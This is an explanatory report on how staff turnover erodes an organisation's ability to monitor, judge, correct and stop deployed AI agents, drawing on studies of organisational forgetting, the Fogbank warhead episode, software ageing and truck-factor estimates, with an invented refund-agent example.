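# Institutional memory loss and the long-term oversight of deployed AI agents

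## What a team must know to oversee an AI agent

An AI agent is a system in which a language model uses software tools to act over many steps, with little or no human approval of each step. Large firms already run many agents. According to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), the American bank BNY reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on one internal platform, and the payments company Stripe reports that each week it merges more than 1,300 code changes written by agents and reviewed by humans.

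An agent can stay in service after the people who set it up have left. Turnover includes resignations, job losses and the many moves to other teams, and it leaves the agent with people who did not write its instructions. Institutional memory is the knowledge from an organisation's past that it can still use. When too much of the knowledge about the agent is lost, the agent may still work, or seem to, but nobody left can explain why it does things the way it does.

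### The agent and its configuration

Definitions of an agent differ from field to field. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which catalogued 30 widely used products, applied four criteria instead of a single definition. A product had to work with little supervision, break a high-level goal into steps (in practice, make at least three tool calls on its own), change something outside the conversation, and adapt to tasks that nobody had spelled out. An agent that only handles refunds would probably fail the last criterion, but it would still need oversight, since a narrow agent with access to the payments system can do plenty of damage.

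The language model inside an agent is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the vendor sets during training. Everything else that determines what the agent does is its configuration. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) reviewed 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records and concluded that many failures that seem to come from the model start elsewhere in the system. To understand its agent, a team therefore has to understand the following parts.

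| Part | What it is | Who usually sets it | Where it usually sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing text that the model receives before any task | The deploying team, often on top of text from the vendor | The team's own code, a web form on a platform, or the vendor's product |
| Instruction file | Project rules that a coding agent reads at the start of every session | Developers on the project | A text file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in the code repository |
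| Tools | The systems the agent can reach | Developers or a platform administrator | Settings files or a web interface |
| Permissions | What the agent may do in those systems | Security staff, plus project settings | Access-control systems and settings files |
| Model version | The model that drives the agent | The vendor, unless the team fixes a version | Settings, or a platform default |
| Stored memory | Notes that carry over from one session to the next | Users, or the agent itself | Files on disk or a database |
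| Monitoring thresholds | The levels at which a person gets an alert | Operations staff | Monitoring software |

Different people control an agent's prompts, memory files and settings, which are stored in different places. In ready-made products, users typically cannot access the vendor's built-in prompt, according to *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026), while memory files are stored on disk and load into every new session. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review, distinguishes personal, project and organisation-wide settings, and a project's settings cannot override the organisation's. A developer looking for the rule behind a refusal may not find it in any file she can open.

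Galster, Abubakar and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, compared five coding tools and found eight configuration mechanisms, ranging from plain text files to scripts that run at fixed moments in a session. Most of these are stored in the code repository, where version control records each change and its author. GitHub Copilot is a partial exception because its project settings and connections to outside tools are managed through a web page, so a successor who searches only the repository will miss them. Business platforms also split configuration between the customer and the platform. On HubSpot's agent builder, which Staufer and colleagues examined as a case study, the customer fills in a prompt template and the platform picks the model, and neither can see everything the other contributed.

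Hsu and colleagues want banks to keep a standard record for each deployed agent. At a minimum, it would cover the model and its version, the surrounding software and its policy settings, the tools, the credentials and roles, the hosting environment, the owner (the named person answerable for the agent's purpose, permissions and behaviour) and the period when that combination was in force. The proposal is a draft and reports no measurements. It describes a case in which a written policy limits an agent to reading data, but the agent's credential also permits writing. Anyone who relies on the policy alone will wrongly believe that the agent cannot write data. This risk is greatest when people run an inherited configuration that they did not write.

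### Monitoring, judging, correcting and stopping

Researchers disagree about what human oversight should include, but *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that they agree spotting and correcting mistakes is a crucial part. A team has to monitor its agent, judge the agent's behaviour against a standard, correct it, and stop it when needed. These tasks require different kinds of knowledge, and a team can lose one kind while keeping the others.

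To monitor an agent, a team must know what is normal for it. Only someone who has watched the agent over several Christmases can quickly tell whether two hundred refunds in an afternoon are a fault or typical of the week after Christmas. Some teams don't even have the raw figures. Staufer and colleagues found no usage monitoring, or only a notice when users hit a usage limit, for 12 of the 30 products in their index.

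To judge an agent's work, a team needs a standard, such as a returns policy, a coding convention or an evaluation set (stored test cases with expected results that the team runs again after each change). Instruction files supply only part of that standard. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, labelled 332 of these files by hand and found testing procedures in 75.9% but security in only 14.8%. The team also needs to know which evidence would reveal a fault, and it can lack this knowledge even if nobody has left. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing agents. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but where their oversight failed, they had never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, even though their success at finding defects varied a great deal.

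Correcting an agent usually means changing its configuration. To do that safely, a maintainer needs to know the rationale, meaning the reason an instruction or setting exists, including the failure its author wanted to prevent. Some instructions are stale, meaning they were correct when written but a later change made them wrong. Others look odd but still prevent something bad. Without the rationale, a maintainer cannot tell which is which, and written reasons are scarce. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) found none in 74.0% of directives.

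Anyone who can stop an agent should know what depends on it, what a half-finished task leaves behind, and who has the authority to decide. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 products they studied. Four others act autonomously with no documented way to stop them, and some business platforms offer only a choice between stopping every agent at once and withdrawing the deployment. On such a platform, a reviewer with doubts about one agent needs to know about all the others before stopping it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for oversight, makes feasibility a separate requirement because effort, cost and the risk of a wrong intervention affect whether anyone can act. Authority is hardest to establish for an orphaned agent, one that can still act although its owner has left or was never recorded.

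*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four conditions for effective oversight: causal power (some available action would avert the risk), self-control, fitting intentions, and epistemic access, which means knowing what to do and when to do it. After turnover, a new reviewer may meet the first three conditions and lack only the knowledge that a predecessor took away. By the paper's standard, overseers need only enough knowledge to meet their objectives. That is helpful because no successor could reconstruct everything a predecessor knew.

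### Where organisations keep what they know

*Organizational Memory*, published in 1991 by the management scholars Walsh and Ungson, is still the usual starting point for work on the subject. It defines organizational memory as "stored information from an organization's history" that people can use in present decisions (quoted in Florescu and Ispas, 2022, *A Literature Review on Organizational Memory from 1991 to 2021*). It also names six places that retain this memory, each of which has a rough counterpart in a team that runs an AI agent.

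Individuals come first, such as the engineer who remembers the weekend when the agent paid people twice. Culture covers shared language and stories, including a team's habit of calling a certain alert "the Tuesday thing" and ignoring it. Transformations, in Walsh and Ungson's sense, are the procedures, rules and systems that turn inputs into outputs. For an agent, these include its configuration and the team's routine for testing a change. Structures are roles, which here means the owner, the reviewer and whoever is on call. Ecology is the workplace's internal environment, which for an agent team might mean who sits close enough to overhear whom. External archives lie outside the organisation, with former employees, partners and consultants, and for an agent also with the model's vendor.

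An agent's configuration is an unusual kind of procedure because the agent can carry it out even if no one remembers it. Clerks who follow a procedure remember at least some of it, and one or two may remember the reasons for it. With an agent, the work can continue smoothly while the team loses its knowledge of how and why it is done.

The scheme has weaknesses and is best used as a list of places to look. Stein and Zwass objected in 1995 that it omits information systems, which for an agent team would include the repository, the logs and the ticket queue. Florescu and Ispas doubt that external archives are much use, since an organisation can hardly ever recover what a dismissed employee knew. Ackerman and Halverson, in *Considering an Organization's Memory*, point out that Walsh and Ungson's article is not empirical and cites no empirical studies.

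Ackerman and Halverson spent 18 months studying a telephone helpline that answered employees' questions about benefits at a Silicon Valley company. This was older office work without AI, but it was not far from what a refund desk does. At the start of one call, the woman answering used a call-tracking system, a staff phone list, a benefits database on a separate terminal, the telephone system and a piece of scrap paper. Ackerman and Halverson found many small memories rather than the single big one that designers of such systems had imagined. At that stage of the call, the woman's mental work was largely knowing which one to use.

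Much of that skill is tacit knowledge, which people use but have not written down and may be unable to state in full. If she left, the databases would remain, but her sense of which one to consult would be lost except among colleagues who had picked it up by working near her. The same is true of an engineer's ability to glance at an agent's log and sense that something is wrong. A handover, the transfer of responsibility for an agent along with the knowledge needed to exercise it, has to include tacit knowledge as well as files.

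### An invented example: the refund agent

The following case is invented. Hardly any real agent is old enough to serve, so the story takes place in 2030.

An online retailer runs an agent that reads refund requests, looks up the order, and either pays the refund or passes the case to a person. The agent is in its fourth year. Ines, a support engineer, wrote the first version and resigned in the second year. Tomasz, from the payments team, extended it and left in the third. Ruth joined four months ago and now reviews the agent's work. She has the configuration but nobody to ask about it. Eight lines of the configuration are shown below.

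| | Part | Line | Can Ruth explain it from the text alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System prompt | Refund orders that customers return within 30 days of delivery. | Yes. It matches the published returns policy. |
| 2 | System prompt | Pay refunds only to the card that paid for the order. | Yes. It blocks an obvious fraud. |
| 3 | System prompt | Do not pay refunds between 23:45 and 00:30. Queue them. | No. |
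| 4 | System prompt | If the order number begins with 7, ask for a photograph first. | No. |
| 5 | Permission | Refund tool: limit €180 per order. Larger refunds go to a person. | In part. A limit makes sense, but why €180? |
| 6 | Model version | Stay on the 2028 model. Do not upgrade. | No. |
| 7 | Stored memory | Customers of Halden Outdoor count as verified. | No. |
| 8 | Monitoring threshold | Alert the duty manager above 40 refunds an hour. | In part. The purpose is plain, but 40 may no longer be unusual. |

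Ines and Tomasz knew the reasons for both lines. Line 3 dates from a night in the first year when the payment provider, closing its daily books at midnight, posted several hundred refunds twice. The retailer has since changed provider, so the line now only delays refunds. Line 4 looks just as arbitrary but is still needed. Numbers beginning with 7 mark goods that outside sellers ship, and the retailer cannot reclaim the money from a seller without a photograph of the damage. Ruth would be wrong about one line whether she deleted both or kept both out of caution.

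No person wrote line 7. The agent saved it after an exchange with a support clerk, and Tomasz could not have explained it either.

Some of what Ruth needs to know isn't written down. For example, the warehouse uses the agent's case notes to plan restocking, and she won't find that out until she switches the agent off.

### Young agents, old organisations

Nobody has yet measured a case as long as Ruth's on real agents of this kind, because the agents are too new. Galster and colleagues date the release of Claude Code and Copilot's agent mode to February 2025, and that of OpenAI's Codex command-line tool to April 2025, so instruction files for those agents have less than two years of history.

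The measurements within that short span are good. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues collected 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 repositories and found that developers had changed 59% to 67% of them, depending on the tool, in more than one commit (a recorded change). Changes were typically one to three days apart. In a hand-checked sample of 100 later edits, 66 added instructions and at most 19 removed any. Zarzycki took a census of 22,854 popular repositories in October 2026 and found instruction files in 26.3%. Four in five of those files had been edited since their creation. But both studies cover public code projects, and they don't record what agents did at run time or who had left the team. A refund agent's prompt sits on a company's private systems. Staufer and colleagues excluded company-internal agents from their index and worked from public documentation and developers' replies.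 *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* describes most research on the people who oversee agents as either conceptual or confined to controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks.

Evidence about long spans comes from research on organisations and ageing software, so applying it to agents is an inference. This is reasonable for the people involved, since engineers who leave an agent team are much like those who leave any other. For the agents themselves, the evidence could make the problem look smaller or larger than it is. A conventional program mostly keeps its behaviour until somebody changes the program or its surroundings. An agent's risks can also shift when a vendor updates the model, as Hsu and colleagues warn, without any explicit decision by the institution that runs it, so knowledge about an agent may go out of date faster than the older studies suggest. On the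 other hand, Ruth could read all eight lines on her first morning, which few people who inherited a thirty-year-old payroll program could have done.

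## How organisations lose knowledge when people leave

Economists and management scholars have measured forgetting in shipyards, an aircraft factory, pizza shops and ambulance companies. These studies covered people who repeated much the same job, and most judged what an organisation still knew by how quickly or cheaply it worked. None involved AI agents, and the percentages they report may not hold for the people who run them.

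### The depreciation model

The standard model treats an organisation's knowledge as a stock that leaks. In every period part of the old stock stops being useful, and new experience tops it up:

K(t) = λ × K(t − 1) + q(t)

Here K(t) is the stock of knowledge in period t, and q(t) is the experience gained during that period, which researchers usually count in units of output such as ships or ambulance runs. The retention rate λ (lambda) is the fraction of last period's stock that is still useful. It ranges from 1, where the organisation loses no knowledge, to 0, where only experience from the latest period counts.

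Researchers cannot observe K directly, so they record something they can, such as hours of labour per ship. They assume that each one-percent rise in K lowers this measure by a fixed percentage, then choose the λ that best fits the data.

Suppose two teams each gain 100 units of experience a year for four years and then none for three. Each year, team A retains 61% of its accumulated experience and team B retains 24%. The first rate comes from a study of aircraft production and the second from a study of ambulance crews, both described below.

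| Year | New experience | Team A (λ = 0.61) | Team B (λ = 0.24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 161 | 124 |
| 3 | 100 | 198 | 130 |
| 4 | 100 | 221 | 131 |
| 5 | 0 | 135 | 31 |
| 6 | 0 | 82 | 8 |
| 7 | 0 | 50 | 2 |

Team B hardly improves after its second year. It can never hold more than about 132 units, which is 100 ÷ (1 − 0.24), while team A is approaching about 256. An outsider might not notice that either team was forgetting, because new experience masks the loss. It becomes visible in year 5, when the new experience stops.

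The people who build an agent learn something from every failure. Once the agent works well, for example by paying refunds correctly every week, the people who watch it have much less to learn from. The organisation's stock of knowledge about the agent may therefore start shrinking before the first builder resigns. This is inferred from the model and not measured.

### Estimates from ships, aircraft and pizza

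The best-known estimate of how fast organisations lose knowledge comes from the Liberty ships, standard cargo vessels that American yards mass-produced during the Second World War. The yards are useful to study because many of them built nearly the same ship and kept monthly records. In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990), Argote, Beckman and Epple estimated that a yard lost 15% to 25% of its knowledge every month. At the higher rate, a yard that stopped building would have about 3% of its knowledge left after a year.

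That figure has not held up well. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) used primary records from the National Archives to control for changes in what the yards were building. He found much slower forgetting and concluded that the true rate may well be zero. César Hidalgo, who studies how economies accumulate knowledge, puts Thompson's estimates at 3% to 6% a month in a passage quoted in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*. He adds that an idle yard would therefore lose half its knowledge in about a year, but this fits only the top of the range, since at 3% a month it would lose about 31%.

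The shipyards may also have learned less than their output suggested. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, an earlier paper by Thompson, examined Calship, one of the largest yards, where output per worker had risen impressively. The rise was strongly associated with more capital per worker and with worse ships, as measured by their chance of developing serious fractures. Some of the apparent learning was therefore due to machinery and haste. If researchers misjudge how much an organisation learned, their estimate of how much it forgot is also suspect.

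Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), studied Lockheed's production of the L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner whose output rose and fell sharply. He estimated that the company retained about 96% of its production experience from month to month, or 61% over a year. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is Forgetting a Problem* describes the Lockheed study as influential and reports a challenge from Nickelsburg and Pilarski, two economists who had analysed the costs of the MD-80 airliner at McDonnell Douglas. They asked whether workers and managers really forget when a production line slows down, or whether other disruptions push costs up. Cost figures alone can't easily settle this, because an aircraft takes more hours to build whether workers have forgotten how to fit a wing or are waiting for parts.

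The fastest loss was in pizza shops. Darr, Argote and Epple, in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations* (1995), followed 36 shops belonging to ten franchise owners and estimated that the shops retained 83% of their knowledge from one week to the next. At that rate, more than half would be gone in a month. Shops learned from one another only if they had the same owner.

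| Study | Setting | Estimated retention | Left after a year without new experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argote, Beckman and Epple | Wartime shipyards | 75–85% a month | 3–14% |
| Thompson | Wartime shipyards | 94–97% a month, possibly 100% | 48–69%, possibly all |
| Benkard | Airliner production | 96% a month | 61% |
| Darr, Argote and Epple | Pizza shops | 83% a week | Practically nothing |

These estimates vary too widely, even between two studies of the same shipyards, to support a general rate. Most also concern speed or cost, whereas a person who oversees an agent mainly has to be right. Some evidence on quality comes from *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?*, which covers 2,732 quality improvement initiatives at 295 suppliers to a car manufacturer and reports that forgetting affected the gains.

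The source of any single annual percentage for the loss of institutional memory is worth checking. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) models how governments might lose the capacity to contest the decisions of advanced AI. The model's yearly decay rate for unused expertise is based partly on a 2009 psychology article, *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, which argues that short-term memory for words does not decay with time.

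### Departures and rusty skills

An organisation can lose knowledge in at least two ways. Experienced people leave, and those who stay forget what they don't practise. The distinction matters because better pay might keep an engineer from resigning but won't stop her from forgetting how the agent's payment tool works.

The early studies found little evidence that turnover caused knowledge loss. Argote, Beckman and Epple added hiring and separation rates to their shipyard equations and found no significant effect on productivity. Darr, Argote and Epple could not link the knowledge losses in the pizza shops to turnover either.

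David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, explain why tests based on turnover rates may fail. Two ambulance companies that each replace one paramedic can have the same turnover rate but lose different amounts of knowledge if one loses a veteran and the other a recent hire. To measure the difference, a researcher needs to know what each person had done before leaving.

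Mississippi logged every emergency ambulance run with the identity of the crew, so David and Brachet could build individual work histories from about 613,000 runs to injured patients between 1991 and 2005. For runs from 2001 onwards, they measured performance as the time from the alert to the patient's arrival at hospital, which averaged 36 minutes. Dispatchers sent whichever ambulance was close and free, so companies could not give the difficult cases to their best people. Doing so would have made experienced crews look slow.

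Their version of the model splits the company's experience into three parts. People who stay retain a fraction λ of their past experience each quarter. The company keeps a fraction γ (gamma) of the value of past experience from people who have left, perhaps because colleagues learned from them. Newcomers' first experience has a weight μ (mu), where 1 means that the company learns as much from a new paramedic's run as from an established paramedic's.

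Without the split, David and Brachet found that a company carried over 69.9% of its experience from one quarter to the next. At that rate, about 24% remains after four quarters (0.699⁴). With the split, they estimated λ at 0.771 and γ at 0.369.

The average paramedic's accumulated experience, after allowing for forgetting, was worth about 209 runs. A quarter later, about 161 runs' worth remains if she stays and about 77 if she leaves, so her departure removes 84 runs' worth beyond the 48 that would have been lost anyway. After a year, about 74 runs' worth remains if she stayed and 4 if she left.

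After also allowing for the difference between newcomers and established staff, David and Brachet attribute about 62% of the forgetting to turnover and 38% to the decay of individual skill. They could not estimate that difference precisely, and the data are consistent with new paramedics contributing as much per run as established ones. Even if they do, the company still loses the experience a veteran had built up before leaving.

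When David and Brachet applied the older method to their own data, higher hiring and separation rates seemed to do great harm, but the effect disappeared once they compared each area only with itself. They suspect the rates had seemed harmful because they were higher at small rural companies, where the drive to hospital is longer. When they tracked individuals in the same data, they found a large turnover effect. The earlier findings of no effect in shipyards and pizza shops are therefore weak evidence that departures do no harm.

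However, a company can lose most of its accumulated experience and still deliver patients only a little later. A 50% increase in a paramedic's experience was associated with a journey about 40 seconds shorter, and each extra day since the last injury call added about one second.

Two of David and Brachet's more general points bear on agents. The first is that if a company doesn't write down its experience, the people who stay can't refresh their memories and newcomers can't learn from it, so both kinds of forgetting get worse. The second is that a change of technology makes old experience less valuable, which reduces the harm when an experienced person leaves. An engineer who has spent two years learning the quirks of one language model loses the use of part of that knowledge when the vendor replaces the model, even if she stays in her job. The 62% could therefore easily be too high for agent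 teams. It could also be too low, because an ambulance company employs many people who do the same job, while only one or two people may know a particular agent well.

There is less evidence from office technology. *Organizational Memory Loss*, an online essay, cites a 2025 study of federal IT projects at 94 American agencies in which employee turnover significantly disrupted outcomes. IT projects resemble an agent team's work more closely than ambulance work does, but the essay gives too little detail to compare the size of the effect.

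### Procedures, roles and knowing who knows what

Some organisations cope with constant turnover. Ton and Huckman, in *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance* (2008), used 48 months of data from the stores of a large American retail chain. On average, higher turnover was associated with lower profit margins and poorer customer service. The negative effect was pronounced in stores whose managers tolerated deviations from the chain's prescribed procedures, but Ton and Huckman found none in stores whose managers insisted on the procedures. Strict managers may also be better managers in other ways, so the procedures might not fully explain the difference.

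A laboratory experiment found a similar result and avoids that problem, because the experimenters assigned groups to conditions. Rao and Argote, in *Organizational Learning and Forgetting* (2006), varied turnover and structure, meaning how far a group had defined roles and procedures. Losing members hurt the structured groups less. A newcomer who steps into a defined role at least knows what the others expect.

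Since an agent's configuration is also an enforced procedure, Ton and Huckman's results suggest that day-to-day performance would dip little or not at all when somebody resigns from an agent team. But a shop in a chain has a head office that wrote the procedures and can still explain or revise them. An agent team may have nobody who can do this for a configuration once the people who wrote it have left.

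Teams rely heavily on knowledge about their own members. The psychologist Daniel Wegner introduced the term transactive memory in the 1980s for a group's shared sense of who knows what. In a couple, for example, one partner may remember birthdays while the other remembers how the boiler works. Each can use what the other knows, provided that both know whom to ask.

Liang, Moreland and Argote tested the idea in *Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance* (1995). They taught people to assemble a radio from a kit, alone or in groups of three, and had groups build one from memory a week later. Groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and made fewer errors. In later work, Moreland and colleagues trained people in one group and then moved them to another. The advantage vanished, even though these people knew as much about radios as before, because they no longer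 knew the people they were working with.

When someone resigns, their team can therefore lose more than that person's own expertise. If only Ines knew that a colleague in the warehouse understood order numbers beginning with 7, then after she leaves he still works at the company, but Ruth doesn't know to ask him. This is relatively easy to prevent, since a list of who knows what takes an afternoon to write. But the list goes out of date as people move, and it can't include a colleague nobody thought of as an expert.

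### Fogbank and the limits of records

Writing more down, a natural response to these losses, can fail badly even in an organisation with strong reasons to keep good records. This happened with Fogbank, a classified material used in some American nuclear warheads.

In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains American nuclear warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried on submarines. The work required a new supply of a material called Fogbank. The United States had made Fogbank at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee in the 1980s, but the production facilities had closed in the 1990s and only a small pilot plant remained. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, says that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew how to make the material had retired or left.

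The NNSA recognised the risk from the start. It planned to open a new factory early enough to allow two years of practice, to use the pilot plant for trials in the meantime, and to develop a substitute as a fallback. According to GAO, it carried out none of the three properly. The factory opened about a year late. Money for the pilot plant went to other programmes after 2003 and only came back in 2004. The agency dropped the substitute early on, partly because the Navy preferred a material with a record in nuclear tests and partly because the agency was confident it could make Fogbank again, having made it before. In its own review of an earlier warhead programme, the agency had warned against this assumption.

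In March 2007 the final batches turned out to have problems. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the cost overrun at $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million for the substitute, which the agency had revived in 2007, and $24 million to keep an assembly plant in Texas on standby. Accounts that give a total of $92 million count the substitute twice.

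TWZ, a defence news site, explains the cause in *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, which draws on a 2009 article in *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, published by the Los Alamos National Laboratory. Most of the original staff were unavailable, so the new team had reconstructed the process from historical records. The result was purer than the old Fogbank because the modern purification step worked better, but that step removed too much of an impurity that a later stage of production depended on. In the 1980s, the purification step had left some of the impurity behind, and nobody had documented, tested or controlled for this.

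More diligent record-keeping in the 1980s would not have filled the gap in the records, because the people who wrote them did not know there was anything to write. They could not have explained it in an exit interview either. Their ignorance did no harm while the old plant kept running in the old way, but it caused problems when somebody improved a step.

People still disagree about what the episode shows. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reproduces the NNSA's answers to the press and public. In them, the agency denies that it ever lost the recipe and calls the trouble normal for any complex new production line, but concedes that retirements complicated the job. In a separate post, the Center argues that the auditors found bad management and no lack of technical expertise.

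The auditors' report supports the first half of that claim. The auditors blame the delay and the extra cost on the failure to carry out the plan, and note that the factory's late start matches the warhead's delay almost exactly. But the agency needed the plan because the knowledge was missing, and it had set aside the lost year for relearning. An organisation that still knew how to make Fogbank would have needed less practice. Better management would have reduced the cost of losing the knowledge, but would not have prevented the loss.

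An agent's performance can depend on similar accidents. A refund agent might handle angry customers well only because of the order of two paragraphs in its system prompt, and its author might never have known. A successor who tidied the prompt or moved the agent to a better model could unknowingly undo this, much as the engineers did with their better purification step. The analogy is imperfect, since an agent is easier to investigate. A team can rerun it with the old prompt and compare the results, which is quicker than rebuilding a chemical plant.

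The Fogbank engineers eventually found out how much of the impurity the process required, and they now add it in a separate step and monitor the amount. The process is now better understood than it was when the original staff were there.

### When turnover helps

March's *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991) makes the classic case for some turnover, based on a computer model. The model represents reality as a list of statements, each true or false. Every member of an organisation has an opinion, right or wrong, on some of them. The organisation also has what March calls a code, its official beliefs as set down in rules and procedures.

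In each round, members adopt some of the code's beliefs, and the code is updated with beliefs from members who are right more often than it is. Both improve at first, but learning stops once everyone agrees, even though some of the shared beliefs are false.

March then lets some members leave in each round and replaces them with newcomers whose opinions are random. An average newcomer knows less than the person she replaces, but she is sometimes right where the code is wrong, so the code can improve. Moderate turnover made the code more accurate, provided that members learned from it quickly. When turnover was too high, people left before they had learned much. March also tried a version in which reality changes. An organisation without turnover fell steadily further behind because its members all held the same outdated beliefs, while one with some turnover kept up better.

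This is a serious argument for anyone who runs agents, because the agents' surroundings change all the time. A team that has worked with the same instructions for three years may no longer notice them. Ruth, four months into the job, is the one most likely to ask why the agent pays no refunds around midnight, and that instruction is out of date.

But March's model gives the organisation two advantages that Ruth lacks. Its code loses nothing when a member leaves, because it contains only beliefs, and beliefs in the model have no rationale to lose. The organisation can also somehow tell which members are right more often than the code. Ruth would be just as puzzled by the instruction to ask for a photograph, even though it still protects the company from losses. Her fresh perspective helps if the team can find out which of her doubts are justified, for example with a good evaluation set or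 by asking somebody who remembers. Otherwise she is guessing, because the turnover that brought her in also removed the knowledge needed to settle her doubts.

*Managing Organizational Forgetting*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article based on a multiyear study of companies, distinguishes accidental from intentional forgetting. Accidental forgetting usually destroys something valuable, while intentional forgetting can rid a company of knowledge that holds it back. Turnover on its own mostly causes accidental forgetting, because people take their knowledge with them whether or not it was worth keeping.

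Outdated knowledge can also be costly, and GAO found an example in the same investigation that examined Fogbank. While refurbishing the B61, a bomb carried by aircraft, the NNSA tested its work against military requirements from the 1960s, one of which specified conditions that the military no longer used. According to GAO, somebody should have reviewed this requirement during a study in 2001 and 2002. The responsible military command took two more years to tell the NNSA that the requirement was unnecessary, and it was not changed until two years after that, in March 2006. In the meantime, the NNSA spent time and money trying to develop a new material to meet it.

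## What happens to software after its authors leave

A machine keeps executing software after its authors leave, just as it does an agent's configuration. Software also has a much longer history. Researchers have followed programs as they passed to new developers, estimated how many people understood them and counted the defects that followed, although none of this evidence comes from AI agents.

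### Naur's theory of a program

Naur (1985) argued in *Programming as Theory Building* that programmers mainly produce knowledge in their own heads, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. He called this knowledge a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. A person has a theory of an activity if she can do it and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program knows what each part of the text corresponds to in the world and why it is written that way. She can also see how a new demand resembles something the program already does, and therefore where a change belongs.

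Naur's case against relying on documents rests largely on people's ability to recognise that two situations are alike. They do this the way they recognise a face or a tune, without criteria they could write down. A longer manual doesn't solve this, because the reader still has to judge whether it covers the situation in front of her.

The main example in Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building" is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Group A had written a good one, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group A gave them the annotated program text, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice. Even so, in several major cases group B ignored facilities that the documentation discussed at length, and proposed additions that would have wrecked the compiler's simple structure. Members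 of group A saw the problem at once and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing design. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without this advice. About ten years on, a member of group A found that the original structure was still visible but that many additions had made it useless.

In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. A dead program can keep running and producing useful results, and its death shows only when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. By this definition, the invented refund agent died when Tomasz left, although it still pays refunds every day. Naur thought that new programmers must work alongside people who already have the theory, and that rebuilding it from documentation alone is "strictly impossible". He advised teams to discard a dead program and solve the problem from scratch, which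 he expected to cost no more than reviving it.

The evidence for this is thin. Naur offered two cases, from his own experience or that of people he knew, and didn't compare the cost of rewriting a program with the cost of reviving it. Following his advice could also discard rules that are still needed. If Ruth replaced the refund agent's prompt with a new one, she would remove the obsolete midnight rule but also lose the rule about photographs, and the retailer would have to rediscover the reason for it by losing money.

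### Ageing through neglect and through repair

Programs can get worse even if their code never changes. The computer scientist David Parnas gave the example of his first software product, built in 1960. It would still do its job perfectly if he could find the right computer, but nobody would want it because users had come to expect far more. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) restates one of Meir Lehman's laws of software evolution, that people must continuously adapt software or it becomes progressively less satisfactory.

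Parnas's other cause of ageing is change itself. In his 1994 paper on software ageing, he called it "ignorant surgery" when people change a program without understanding its design. Anyone who wants to understand the program afterwards has to know both the original rules and the exceptions the changes introduced. After many such changes, neither the original designers nor the people who made the changes understand the program.

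This is worse than what Naur described, because a team can lose its understanding of a program before the author leaves. It also leaves an inheritor with no safe default. If Ruth leaves the refund agent alone, its instructions will fit the business less well as the business changes. If she adds exceptions to rules she doesn't understand, the next reviewer will find the prompt harder to follow than she did. Instruction files tend to grow, so there are many chances for this to happen.

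### Counting the people who understand a system

The truck factor of a software project is the smallest number of people whose departure would put it in serious trouble. The name comes from imagining that those developers are hit by a truck. Researchers can't directly observe who understands a program, so they infer this from records of who changed each file. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (Avelino, Passos and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that many later studies use.

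The method first gives each person a score for each file:

score = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the person created the file and 0 if not. DL is the number of changes she has made to it, and AC is the number that everyone else has made. A person counts as one of the file's authors if her score is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest score for that file.

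Suppose Ines created a code file that connects the refund agent to the payment system and changed it five times. Tomasz changed it twelve times, and Ruth has changed it once.

| Person | FA | DL | AC | Score | Share of highest score | Author? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 1 | 5 | 13 | 4.36 | 94% | Yes |
| Tomasz | 0 | 12 | 6 | 4.64 | 100% | Yes |
| Ruth | 0 | 1 | 17 | 2.53 | 55% | No |

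Now suppose there are ten such files. Ines is an author of six and Tomasz of five, including three they share. Ruth is the only author of the other two. The algorithm repeatedly removes the person with the most files until fewer than half the files still have an author. Removing Ines leaves seven files with an author, and removing Tomasz as well leaves only Ruth's two, so the truck factor is 2. Ines and Tomasz have both already left the retailer.

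Many real software projects would be in trouble if one or two developers left. Of the 133 popular open-source systems that Avelino and colleagues analysed in 2016, 34% had a truck factor of 1 and another 31% had one of 2. The highest figure was 57, for the core of the Linux operating system. The estimates depend on what the researcher counts. Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs, scored 250 when the count included thousands of small installation recipes from outside contributors, and 2 without them.

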